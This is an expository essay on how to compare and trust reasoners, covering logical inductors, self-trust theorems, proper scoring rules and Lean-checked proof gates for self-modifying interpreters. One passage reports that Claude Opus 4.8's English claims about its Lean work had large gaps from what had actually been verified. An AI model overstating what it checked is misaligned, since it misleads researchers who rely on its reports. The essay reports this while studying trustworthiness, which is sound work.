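*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers what an agent could gain by revising itself if it had as much time as it needed. Let A be all the outside information the agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher's answers. Let C(A) be the class of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve.

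The agent may rewrite its solver, its tests and even the procedure that does the rewriting. If a program with access to A can carry out each of these changes, then every problem the agent learns to solve is in C(A), because one fixed program with access to A could simulate the whole process. The agent therefore cannot decide which programs with access to A eventually halt, however much it revises itself.

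The agent can still become much faster, for example by storing more and more answers in a table and looking them up instead of working them out again. So the theorem doesn't limit practical improvement, and it gives no reason to think two agents in the same class are equally good under a deadline.

Lu also studies when an agent can safely stop asking its teacher. Suppose a hidden rule picks some of the last three binary digits of a number and checks whether their sum is odd. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. These answers fit both the rule that adds the last two digits and the rule that uses only the first of the three. If the agent had asked about 1 instead of 6, the answers would have fit only one rule, and the agent could then have answered every future question without the teacher.

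This guarantee depends on knowing that the rule uses only those three digits. Lu proves that no program can work out such facts for arbitrary code, because such a program could solve a halting problem. Someone has to supply the facts or prove them for the particular case.

In one of Lu's experiments, an agent revised its own method of choosing questions after the kinds of inputs it usually faced changed. Averaged over the stages of questioning, it could guarantee correct answers for 49.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 9.4 per cent for an agent that kept its old method. But a simple greedy rule for choosing questions from the current sample reached 53.2 per cent. The greedy rule made 768 visits to sample inputs per episode, while the self-revising agent made 49,920.

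## The view that a better reasoner cannot be cheaply exploited

A proof search that reaches its deadline without a proof gives no answer, but its user may still have to act. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such a program could be written to cooperate only when it finds a proof that the other will. If it has no proof either way about an unfamiliar program, it needs a probability that the program will cooperate.

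De Finetti's betting argument requires probabilities that never commit their owner to a set of bets that loses money in every case. In mathematics, this demands logical omniscience. If you would bet at even odds on whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, anyone who knows Cole's factors can take your money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, therefore restrict the opponent. They require only that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly should win an unlimited amount from the reasoner while risking a limited one. They call a reasoner that meets this requirement a logical inductor. As a way of comparing reasoners, the criterion is:

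> B is better than A if B is a logical inductor and A is not.

### The market and its traders

The reasoner's probabilities are prices. If the price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell a share in φ for 75 cents that day. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ lists the prices on day n.

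A deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences, written Dₙ on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has had time to find.

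On day n, a trader writes a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The rule can use all prices through day n, but the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if it writes the rule in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits a market if the values of its holdings, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

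> A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can exploit this market by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader's worst position is on day 19, when 19 shares that cost $9.50 might still be worthless. On day 20 the sentence becomes true in every plausible world, so the trader is $10 ahead and gains another 50 cents each day after that.

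A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. If PA is sound, it proves neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), but in every plausible world exactly one of them is true. If their prices were 20 and 30 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 50 cents and be certain to receive $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for convenience. A stricter limit on the traders' running time would give inductors that run faster but detect fewer patterns.

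### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable inductor exists for every deductive process. Constructing one is difficult because traders can react to the prices it sets. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader who bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would always win. The continuity rule excludes this trader. A trader who moves gradually from buying to selling as the price rises will trade nothing at some price in between, and the inductor can set that price.

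The algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists all efficient traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and running the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows.
2. It gives each trader k a copy for every whole-dollar budget b. The copy scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b trades at 2^(−k−b) of its normal size. All the copies together can lose at most $2.
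4. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most $1.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. Given any list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade, we can raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because this adjustment is continuous, it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

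If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would have no limit. But the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. This proves that such a market exists, but the search takes far too long for the method to be practical.

### What an inductor learns

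The other properties follow from the criterion, usually because some trader would get rich if they failed. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for everything else.

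An inductor over PA therefore never becomes certain of Con(PA). But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, so an inductor can come to trust a stronger theory in a limited way that the Löbian obstacle doesn't block. This trust is only in the theory's consistency, so the inductor would extend it even to PA + ¬Con(PA), which has a false axiom.

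Many simpler methods also reach probability 1 for every theorem eventually, for instance by waiting for the proofs. An inductor recognises patterns sooner:

> If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are all theorems, and a program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't imply that it always will. For each input n, running the program proves the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2", but this may take vastly longer than n days. The inductor still learns to give the sentence a high probability by day n. If it didn't, a trader could wait for one of these sentences to cost less than 90 cents, buy a share, wait for the proof and start again. This would earn at least 10 cents each time and never put more than a dollar at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn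 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

The inductor also learns that the probabilities of the three outputs should add up to 1, even when it can't tell which output is right. But it never becomes certain that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove that generalisation. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should approach certainty in a generalisation as it sees all the instances. No computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit.

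Where there is no usable pattern, an inductor's probabilities follow frequencies. For example, suppose that one in ten of a series of digits of π is a 7, and that the digits are too distant for any efficient method to predict. If no efficient rule can select a group with a different proportion of 7s, the inductor's probability for "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.1. Accuracy dominance gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9 for such a digit, but a trader would make a large profit from a market that stayed at 0.9.

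Inductors are also calibrated. This property concerns the sentences whose price on day n is between a and b, selected from an efficiently listed sequence of sentences that the axioms settle.

> If infinitely many sentences qualify, and the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to a number between a and b.

Dawid's theorem shows only that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated, whereas this one concerns which sentences are actually true. But it applies only if the fraction of true sentences converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made up of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of π is even. An inductor that can't predict the digits gives each sentence a probability of about one half, which is reasonable. But every cluster contains at least 90 per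 cent of the sentences up to that point, so the fraction of true sentences is above 90 per cent after a true cluster and below 10 per cent after a false one, and the inductor looks badly calibrated.

A stronger theorem deals with bias. Suppose an efficient rule, which may depend continuously on the prices, selects infinitely many sentences from the sequence. Then the average difference between price and truth on the selected sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is 0. It is certain to converge if the selected sentences are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out the truth of each one before the inductor has to price the next.

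### Trust in a later self

Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n. The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the inductor's day-n estimate of P_f(n)(φₙ) tends to 0 as n grows. In the limit, the inductor does not predict that its probability for φₙ will rise or fall.

The self-trust theorem (4.12.4 in the paper) goes further. It uses a threshold p and a small width δ. The weight I is 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises linearly in between. The indicator [φₙ] is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false.

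> Eₙ([φₙ] · I) ≥ p · Eₙ(I) − εₙ, where the error εₙ tends to 0.

Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above p, is at least p. This has the form of Total Trust, with a blurred threshold and a shrinking error. A companion theorem gives the same result for estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose it kept failing by 5 cents. On day n, a trader could receive 5 cents for taking on a holding worth [φₙ] · I − p · I. On day f(n), the trader would sell I shares of φₙ. Their price is above p whenever I is above 0, so the sale would bring in at least p · I. This would cover the p · I the trader owes on the holding, leaving the 5 cents as profit.

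With an exact threshold, the theorem would be false. Gödel's coding technique lets us write a sentence φₙ, "P_f(n)(φₙ) < 0.5", that is true exactly when its own later price is below 0.5. Exact self-trust would require giving φₙ a probability of at least 0.5 on the condition that its later price is at least 0.5, but φₙ is false under that condition.

The blurred threshold avoids the contradiction because the later price ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will be on. Suppose the inductor considers later prices of 0.4999 and 0.5001 equally likely. Then φₙ is true only in the first case, and different ways of testing the later price give these results:

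| Test of the later price | Eₙ(I) | Eₙ([φₙ] · I) | p · Eₙ(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weight rises from 0 at 0.50 to 1 at 0.51 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Weight rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Trust requires the third column to be at least as large as the fourth. With the exact test, the third column falls short by 0.25, however close the two possible prices are. With a weight that starts to rise at 0.50, it falls short by 0.0025, and the shortfall shrinks to zero as the later price approaches 0.5. With a weight that starts to rise at 0.49, the third column is large enough. So the inductor's probability for φₙ would be near 0 given that its later price was exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given only that the price was extremely close to 0.5.

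Sentences like this also resemble weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so that every deterministic forecaster fails. An inductor is deterministic, and if a test split its prices at exactly 0.5, all the sentences priced below 0.5 would be true and all those priced above it false. An inductor can still satisfy the calibration theorem, which, like Foster and Hart's continuous calibration, uses weights that change gradually.

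The error εₙ matters when the inductor assigns a low probability to a high later price. If Eₙ(I) is 0.001 and εₙ is still 0.01, the inequality holds even if the inductor expects φₙ to be false whenever its later price is high.

### Inductors as a ranking

The criterion divides markets into inductors and non-inductors but doesn't rank the inductors. It also doesn't depend on prices over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it an inductor, so an inductor could price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days. A market that had excellent prices for a billion days and then deteriorated might not be one. A trustor therefore can't tell from a record of prices whether a reasoner is an inductor, and knowing that it is one gives no assurance about its price for any sentence today. Similarly, the theorems about learning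 guarantee that Pₙ(φₙ) is within 0.01 of the right value from some day onwards, but don't limit how late that day may be.

Two inductors over the same deductive process can also differ greatly in accuracy. Garrabrant (2016), in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, starts with any inductor P over PA and the sentences φₙ, defined as "Pₙ(φₙ) < 1/2". P's prices for these sentences tend to 1/2. Garrabrant then constructs a second inductor, Q, that even traders with enough time to calculate Pₙ(φₙ) cannot exploit. These traders can determine whether φₙ is true, so Q's prices must approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. On these sentences, P's Brier score tends to 0.25 and Q's tends to 0.

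The average of P and Q is not an inductor, though a trustor who can't choose between them might consider using it. The average's price for φₙ tends to 0.75 when φₙ is true and 0.25 when it is false. A trader who buys when the price is above 50 cents and sells when it is below will make about 25 cents per trade. Yet the average has a Brier score of about 0.06 on these sentences, much better than P's. So a market that a simple trader can exploit may be closer to the truth than one that no efficient trader can exploit.

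*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that no fixed list of prices can meet the criterion. Roughly, the axioms leave an endless series of yes-or-no questions open, and the price of some string of answers must shrink towards 0 as the string gets longer. A trader who buys shares in longer and longer parts of this string can hold more and more shares that might all pay, while spending only a limited sum. The limit of an inductor's own prices is a fixed list, so it fails the criterion, even though it is coherent and gives every theorem probability 1. The inductor meets the criterion while only approaching that state.

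The self-trust theorem comes closest to a ranking, since it implies that an inductor on day n learns to defer to itself on day f(n). But it compares only different stages of the same market, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular later stage is better. If a fault set all the prices to 0 on day 1,000, the inductor would reason worse than on day 999, and the theorem would still hold because it concerns only the limit.

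### When one inductor should trust another

The argument for self-trust depends on a trader who buys on one day and sells on another in the same market. If the adviser is a different inductor, the trader can't sell to the first inductor at the second one's prices, so trust between them needs a separate argument.

In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns have been studying when people can justifiably trust an AI, using one inductor to represent human progress and another to represent the AI. They adapt Dorst and colleagues' results on deference to apply to inductors, which obey the laws of probability only in the limit. This gives them an abstract definition of a trustworthy adviser. They then examine whether specific proposals satisfy it, with Berns concentrating on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

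They did most of this work with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski asked to verify everything in Lean. When he released the working notes, Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems. He had found several large gaps between the model's English claims and what had been checked in Lean, and he suspected there were more. The self-trust theorem and the equivalence of Total Trust and Value have published proofs. In the newer work, Lean has confirmed formal statements, but the claim that they describe when one inductor should trust another remains a conjecture until people have compared them with their intended meaning.

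Even if the results are as described, the model is simple. Its reasoners take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in one box only if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts, which an influential adviser might well produce. It covers what an AI's training should aim for, but not whether the trained system will pursue that aim.

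## Where the criteria rank the same reasoners differently

Ten mathematical sentences are enough for the criteria to rank the same reasoners differently. Suppose five of the sentences are true and five are false, and four reasoners each assign a probability to every sentence.

- W, a weak theorem prover, proves two of the true sentences and refutes two of the false ones. It gives the other six a probability of 1/2.
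- S uses a sound extension of W's theory. It settles the same four sentences and two more, one true and one false, and gives the other four a probability of 1/2.
- H, a heuristic program, proves nothing. It picks an answer to every question and gives that answer a probability of 0.9. Nine of its answers are right. Its one mistake is a false sentence that it considers 90 per cent likely.
- C gives every sentence a probability of 1/2.

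S searches more slowly than W. At an early deadline, W already has its four answers, but S has only two, one proof and one refutation. The table gives the total penalty over all ten sentences.

| Reasoner | Sentences settled | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 1.50 | 4.16 |
| S | 6 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| H | 0 | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| C | 0 | 2.50 | 6.93 |
| S at the early deadline | 2 | 2.00 | 5.55 |

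A settled sentence adds no loss, and a probability of 1/2 adds 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.693 on the logarithmic score. H's loss for each right answer is 0.01 on the Brier score and 0.105 on the logarithmic score, and its loss for its mistake is 0.81 and 2.303 respectively.

As a theory, S is better than W. H is best on the Brier score, but S is best on the logarithmic score. If a probability of 0.9 counts as an assertion, H asserts something false, so it is not a sound theory. At the early deadline, W does better than S on both scores.

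Calibration gives the oddest ranking. C, W and S are all perfectly calibrated, because half of the sentences to which each gives 1/2 are true. H gives 0.9 to six sentences, of which five are true, and 0.1 to four, all of which are false, so its calibration score is about 0.007, where 0 is perfect. H is perfectly calibrated only if we count just the answer to which it gives 0.9 for each sentence, since 90 per cent of those answers are right. Calibration therefore ranks C above H, even though C's probabilities don't distinguish true sentences from false ones. C also needs the least computation.

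### Scores as mixtures of decisions

Two strictly proper scores rank H and S in opposite orders. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) relates such scores to simple decisions with two options. For example, suppose a ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if a sentence is true. Someone who gives the sentence a probability of q buys the ticket if q is above c. Compared with someone who knows whether the sentence is true, they lose c dollars by buying when it is false and 1 − c dollars by not buying when it is true.

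Many everyday decisions have this form. In Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), for example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5, so her decision is like deciding whether to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, with stakes five times as high.

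Schervish's representation adds up the losses at every price, giving each price a weight m(c):

> penalty = ∫₀¹ (loss at price c) · m(c) dc

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. If the sentence is true, someone who gives it probability q won't buy at any price from q to 1. Their penalty is the integral of 2(1 − c) over that range, which is (1 − q)². With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the penalty is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q, the logarithmic score. This weight is 4 at a price of 50 cents but about 101 at 1 cent or 99 cents. The spherical score gives the most weight to prices near 50 cents.

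Every proper score for yes-or-no questions has this form if it satisfies some mild conditions. Conversely, any choice of weights gives a proper score, and it is strictly proper if the weights are positive at almost every price. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much each decision matters. Foster and Hart state more generally that a score is proper if and only if it is the loss from acting optimally on the forecast in some decision problem.

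At 40 cents a ticket, S buys tickets on the three sentences it has proved and the four it is unsure about. Five of these tickets pay, so S gains $2.20. H buys six tickets, of which five pay, and gains $2.60. At 80 cents, S buys only the three tickets that are certain to pay and gains 60 cents. H buys the same six tickets and gains only 20 cents, partly because its losing ticket now costs 80 cents instead of 40.

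| Price of a ticket | Better reasoner | Its advantage on the Brier score | Its advantage on the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 cents | S | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 10 to 67 cents | H | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 67 to 90 cents | S | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Above 90 cents | S | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Over all prices, H wins by 0.10 on the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives the extreme prices more weight, and S wins by 0.48 on it.

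*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) recommends plotting each forecaster's average loss against the price, in a graph called a Murphy diagram. One forecaster is at least as good as another on every proper score if and only if its curve is never higher. The curves of H and S cross, so some proper scores rank H higher and others rank S higher.

The choice of strictly proper score can matter in practice. According to Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, researchers often find that it makes little difference, but they usually try only a few popular scores. When Merkle and Steyvers applied a much wider range to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly depending on the score.

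A user who knows which decisions are coming can choose a score to match. Levinstein shows that the Brier score is right for someone who will be offered a ticket at a random price, with every price equally likely. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, interpret the logarithmic score as the growth of a gambler's money. Before each answer comes out, the gambler stakes a fraction q of their money on "true" and the rest on "false", at even odds. Over the ten sentences, a gambler who starts with $1 ends with $16 by following W, $64 by following S, $39.67 by following H, and $1 by following C.

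Real decisions rarely match either pattern exactly. Levinstein points out that a homeowner would pay much more for fire insurance if the probability of a fire were 1 in 100 than if it were 1 in 10,000. The difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million has almost no practical effect, but the logarithmic score gives it a lot of weight.

### Rankings that carry over

A sound extension is also more accurate under certain conditions. Moving a probability closer to the truth never increases the penalty under a proper score for a single yes-or-no question, so the following holds for any score that adds up such penalties:

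> Suppose S is a sound extension of W, has settled everything W has settled by the time of the comparison, and gives every other sentence the same probability as W does. Then S scores at least as well as W.

If the score is strictly proper, S does better whenever it settles a sentence that W was unsure about.

The condition about the other sentences matters. Suppose a reasoner knows that a huge number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and gives the right answer a probability of 1/7 and the two wrong ones 3/7 each. It then proves that one of the wrong answers is wrong and updates by conditional probability, which raises the right answer to 1/4 and the remaining wrong one to 3/4. It has proved one more truth, but its Brier score has risen from 1.10 to 1.125. Leaving those two probabilities at 1/7 and 3/7 would have reduced the score to 0.92, but they would have been incoherent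 because they add up to only 4/7.

Some philosophers use cases like this to argue that the Brier score is a bad measure of accuracy. Park replies in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* that this conclusion is somewhat hasty. The higher Brier penalty reflects a real disadvantage, because someone offered a ticket on the remaining wrong answer for 50 cents would have refused it before the proof but would now buy it and lose. The logarithmic score, however, depends only on the probability of the right answer, and it improves from 1.95 to 1.39. By Good's theorem, before knowing what the proof would show, the reasoner could not have expected it to make either score worse.

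*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows that if two forecasters make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule.

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) shows that one forecaster can have a better expected score than another under every measure that rewards honest estimates of an average, without knowing everything the other knows. Suppose two people estimate the total of four dice. Ann has seen two of the dice and adds 7 to their sum, while Ben has seen a third and adds 10.5 to it. Both are calibrated, but Ann's estimates vary more because she knows more. She therefore has the better expected score under all these measures, even though Ben has seen a die she hasn't. The paper also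 proves that one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another under all these measures exactly when the first one's forecasts are more spread out in a precise sense (the "convex order").

Real forecasters often don't meet such conditions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) recounts Andrew Patton's finding that rankings can depend on the score when a forecaster uses a wrong model or estimates it from limited data. Correcting H's probabilities to match its record, which replaces 0.9 with 5/6 and 0.1 with 0, leaves H and S unranked. S still does better at prices above about 67 cents.

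Other rankings carry over only in part:

| If B … | then B … | but B may still … |
|---|---|---|
| gives the same answers as A and never takes longer | has at least as many answers at any deadline | give worse probabilities where it has no answer |
| accuracy-dominates A on one score | has a better expected score on that measure, whatever the trustor's probabilities | do worse on another score or in a particular decision |
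| has A's Total Trust | is at least as accurate as A under every strictly proper score, by A's expectation | do worse in fact |
| is calibrated and A is not | gives probabilities that people can take at face value | be useless, as C is |
| ranks above A in the Blackwell order, and both are calibrated | has an expected score at least as good under every proper score | take too long |
| is a logical inductor and A is not | avoids unlimited losses to efficient traders | do worse on any ten sentences |

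The coherent rain forecast (0.75, 0.75) dominates the incoherent forecast (0.95, 0.55) on the Brier score. But if a ticket that pays $1 for rain in the morning costs 80 cents, only the incoherent forecaster buys it, and that forecaster gains if it rains in the morning.

A small change to a source can undo its ranking in the Blackwell order. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which one source gives a positive signal with probability p when a hypothesis is true and probability 0.5 when it is false. Another source ranks above it if p is 0.625, but not if p is 0.63.

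One reasoner can make better decisions than another under every weighting of false positives against false negatives and still benefit from the other's information. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives an example with two measurements used to classify objects. Decisions based on one measurement have a lower expected loss than decisions based on the other under every weighting, but using both reduces the loss further. The example also contradicts one direction of a theorem in Schervish's paper, and Tasche thinks the theorem may have needed an extra assumption.

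### Does one false assertion outweigh many good estimates?

The best reason to prefer S to H is that mathematicians build on earlier results, and an argument can safely use any number of S's settled answers as premises. A proof that uses all ten of H's answers has a false premise. Someone who correctly gave each of H's answers an independent 90 per cent chance of being right would give all ten together only a 35 per cent chance.

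When people use each answer separately, H's mistake affects only one decision. A person buying tickets at 40 cents gains more by following H, even after paying for the ticket on the false claim. A defender of the accuracy view can therefore reply that the sound-theory criterion rejects nine good estimates because of one bad one.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize the same mistake differently. Another program, U, is certain of all ten answers and wrong about one. Its Brier score is 1.00, the same as S's. Its logarithmic score is infinite, far worse than C's, and a gambler who bet according to U's probabilities would lose everything.

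*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies the stricter requirement that, on questions with several possible answers, every forecast that favours the right answer should score better than every forecast that favours a wrong one. Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score guarantees this. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets a Brier penalty of 0.653 if the first answer is right. A forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 favours the first answer, but gets a smaller penalty of 0.520 if the second is right.

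Ahmadian wants any forecast that favours the right answer to score better than any forecast that favours a wrong one. With three possible answers, adding any penalty above 1/6 to the Brier score of each forecast that favours a wrong answer guarantees this order. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score already produces it without a penalty, so the dispute about H and S is about whether one large error should outweigh several small ones in the total score.

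An extra penalty for wrong answers would not necessarily help S, because a probability of 1/2 has to count as either "true" or "false". If it always counts as "false", S gets two of the sentences it left open wrong, while H gives only one wrong answer.

Schervish's representation offers a way to punish false assertions without treating uncertainty as an answer, by adding weight to a decision at a high price. At 80 cents, H loses 0.80 compared with someone who knows all the answers, and S loses 0.40. Adding a weight of m to this decision raises H's total loss to 0.90 + 0.8m and S's to 1.00 + 0.4m. S has the lower loss whenever m is above 0.25, and the score is still strictly proper.

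Someone who can consult both reasoners can use S's answers where S has settled the question and H's probabilities elsewhere. If S has refuted the false sentence that H got wrong, the combination's Brier score is 0.04 and its logarithmic score is 0.42. Otherwise the scores are 0.84 and 2.62. Either way, the combination beats H and S on both scores.

### Worlds, records and expectations

Nobody can calculate these totals before knowing the answers. Schervish distinguishes between who has forecast better so far and who will forecast better in the future, and warns that a method suited to one question may not suit the other.

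Suppose a trustor believes that H's favoured answers are right 85 per cent of the time and knows that S will settle six sentences. The trustor expects a total Brier score of 1.30 for H and 1.00 for S, and so prefers S. When the answers come out, H has done better. To expect H to beat S, the trustor would have to believe that H's favoured answers are right more than 88.75 per cent of the time under the Brier score, or more than about 92 per cent under the logarithmic score.

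This trustor shouldn't let H decide everything either, even though they expect H to beat a guess of 1/2 on the Brier score. When tickets cost 88 cents, H buys them, and the trustor expects to lose 3 cents on each.

The trustor may be wrong about H, like the farmer who trusted a worthless almanac. A record can correct such mistakes, but a record of ten sentences is short. If H were right only 80 per cent of the time, and its answers were independent, it would still have a 38 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Its expected Brier score over ten sentences, however, would be 1.70, worse than W's. A defender of records would therefore ask for a longer one before preferring H to W.

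Requiring a better score in every possible world avoids relying on the trustor's beliefs or on luck, but it rarely ranks one reasoner above another. If S's new axioms might be false, W scores better than S in a world where S has "proved" a falsehood. Once the trustor has established that the six settled answers are right, S scores better than W in every remaining world. But S still doesn't dominate H, because in some of those worlds H is right about all four of the other sentences. Someone who insists on dominance can reply that S and H should be left unranked, because any preference between them depends on how likely those worlds are, which the trustor has to judge.

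### Does time count?

At the early deadline, S still has the stronger theory but scores worse than W. A defender of the sound-theory criterion can blame S's search, since every proof in W's theory is also available to S. The programmer could make S spend half its time running W's search. If W finds its four answers in the first half of the available time, S will also have them by the deadline. S then settles at least as much as W, but has less time for sentences that only its own theory can settle.

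The comparison with H also depends on the deadline. At the early deadline, H beats S on the logarithmic score as well, 3.25 to 5.55. With no deadline, S eventually reaches a perfect total of 0 on both scores if its axioms settle all ten sentences.

A trustor who doesn't know when they will need the answers can average over the possible deadlines, as Schervish's representation averages over prices. Let d be the probability that the early deadline applies. If it doesn't apply, S has time to settle six sentences. The expected Brier score is 1 + d for S, 1.50 for W and 0.90 for H. S is better than W if d is below one half, but H is best for every value of d. On the logarithmic score, S has the best expected total if d is below about 17 per cent, and H does if d is higher.

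## What proof checkers have certified so far

Mathematicians wrote most of the proofs behind these criteria for other people to check, but computers have checked some related results about theories and programs. Few of the computer-checked results compare two reasoners directly, but several establish part of what a trustor would want to know before replacing one reasoner with another.

### Changing an interpreter only with proof

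In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin considers programs that can rewrite the interpreter that runs them. Some Lisp dialects have allowed this since the 1980s. It makes programs hard to reason about, because the meaning of a line can change while the program runs, so language designers turned to more limited features. Amin argues that proof checkers now make it practical to allow such changes if each one comes with a proof.

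In this pattern, a proposer suggests a change to a system and supplies evidence for it. A gate checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. As with any checked proof, nobody needs to trust the proposer. A better proposer finds acceptable changes sooner, but better search alone doesn't widen the range of changes the gate would accept, as in Lu's program-repair experiment.

Amin's main example is a reflective tower, in which one interpreter runs the user's program, a second runs the first, and so on without end. Each interpreter's rule for applying functions is ordinary data, which a program can change by running a command one level up. In this language the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) has the value 3. The expression (2 3 4) initially has no value, because 2 is not a function.

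The gate requires a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, which here means that every call that already gave a result still gives the same one. For example, a change that makes a number act as multiplication passes, because (2 3 4) gains the value 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6. This requirement is looser than the logicians' notion of conservative extension, because it allows an expression already in the old language, such as (2 3 4), to gain a value.

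In *lean-emerald*, a short version of the tower that Amin published under the name namin, the gate holds a list of approved changes, each with its proof, and installs nothing else. Its main theorem in Lean is roughly:

> If a program without side effects has a value in the original tower, it has the same value after any series of admitted changes.

When this gate rejects a change, that shows only that the change isn't on the list. The gate rejects multiplication too if the list is empty. No valid proof could exist for doubling, as (+ 1 2) shows, but *lean-emerald* doesn't list this result among its theorems.

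The policy protects old answers but places no condition on new ones, so a change that gave (2 3 4) the value 9, or 0, would also pass. A trustor who relies on the policy knows that the new system is no worse on calls that used to work, but needs a separate proof that its additional answers are right. The theorem covers only values, not how long the new interpreter takes to compute them.

Programs can also change the gate's policy from a higher level of the tower. *lean-grey*, another of Amin's formalisations, has a safety theorem for this case. It assumes that every policy in the tower, and every possible replacement, admits only conservative changes, whatever rule is currently in force. The Lean-checked proof shows that running any program then preserves both the old results and the soundness of the policies.

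The assumption is necessary. Lean also verifies a counterexample in which a policy that accepts everything lets a program install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. One of the project's test runs falls outside the theorem because it replaces a policy that rejects everything with one that accepts everything. The run then installs the multiplication rule, which is harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the next change will be.

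Someone therefore has to establish from outside the tower that the policies are sound. The *lean-grey* documentation suggests that no program in the tower could verify this itself, but lists that claim as not yet formalised.

### Adding axioms through a gate

The *climber* project uses the same pattern to strengthen a formal theory. Each change adds a new kind of axiom, and the gate requires a Lean proof that all axioms of that kind are true.

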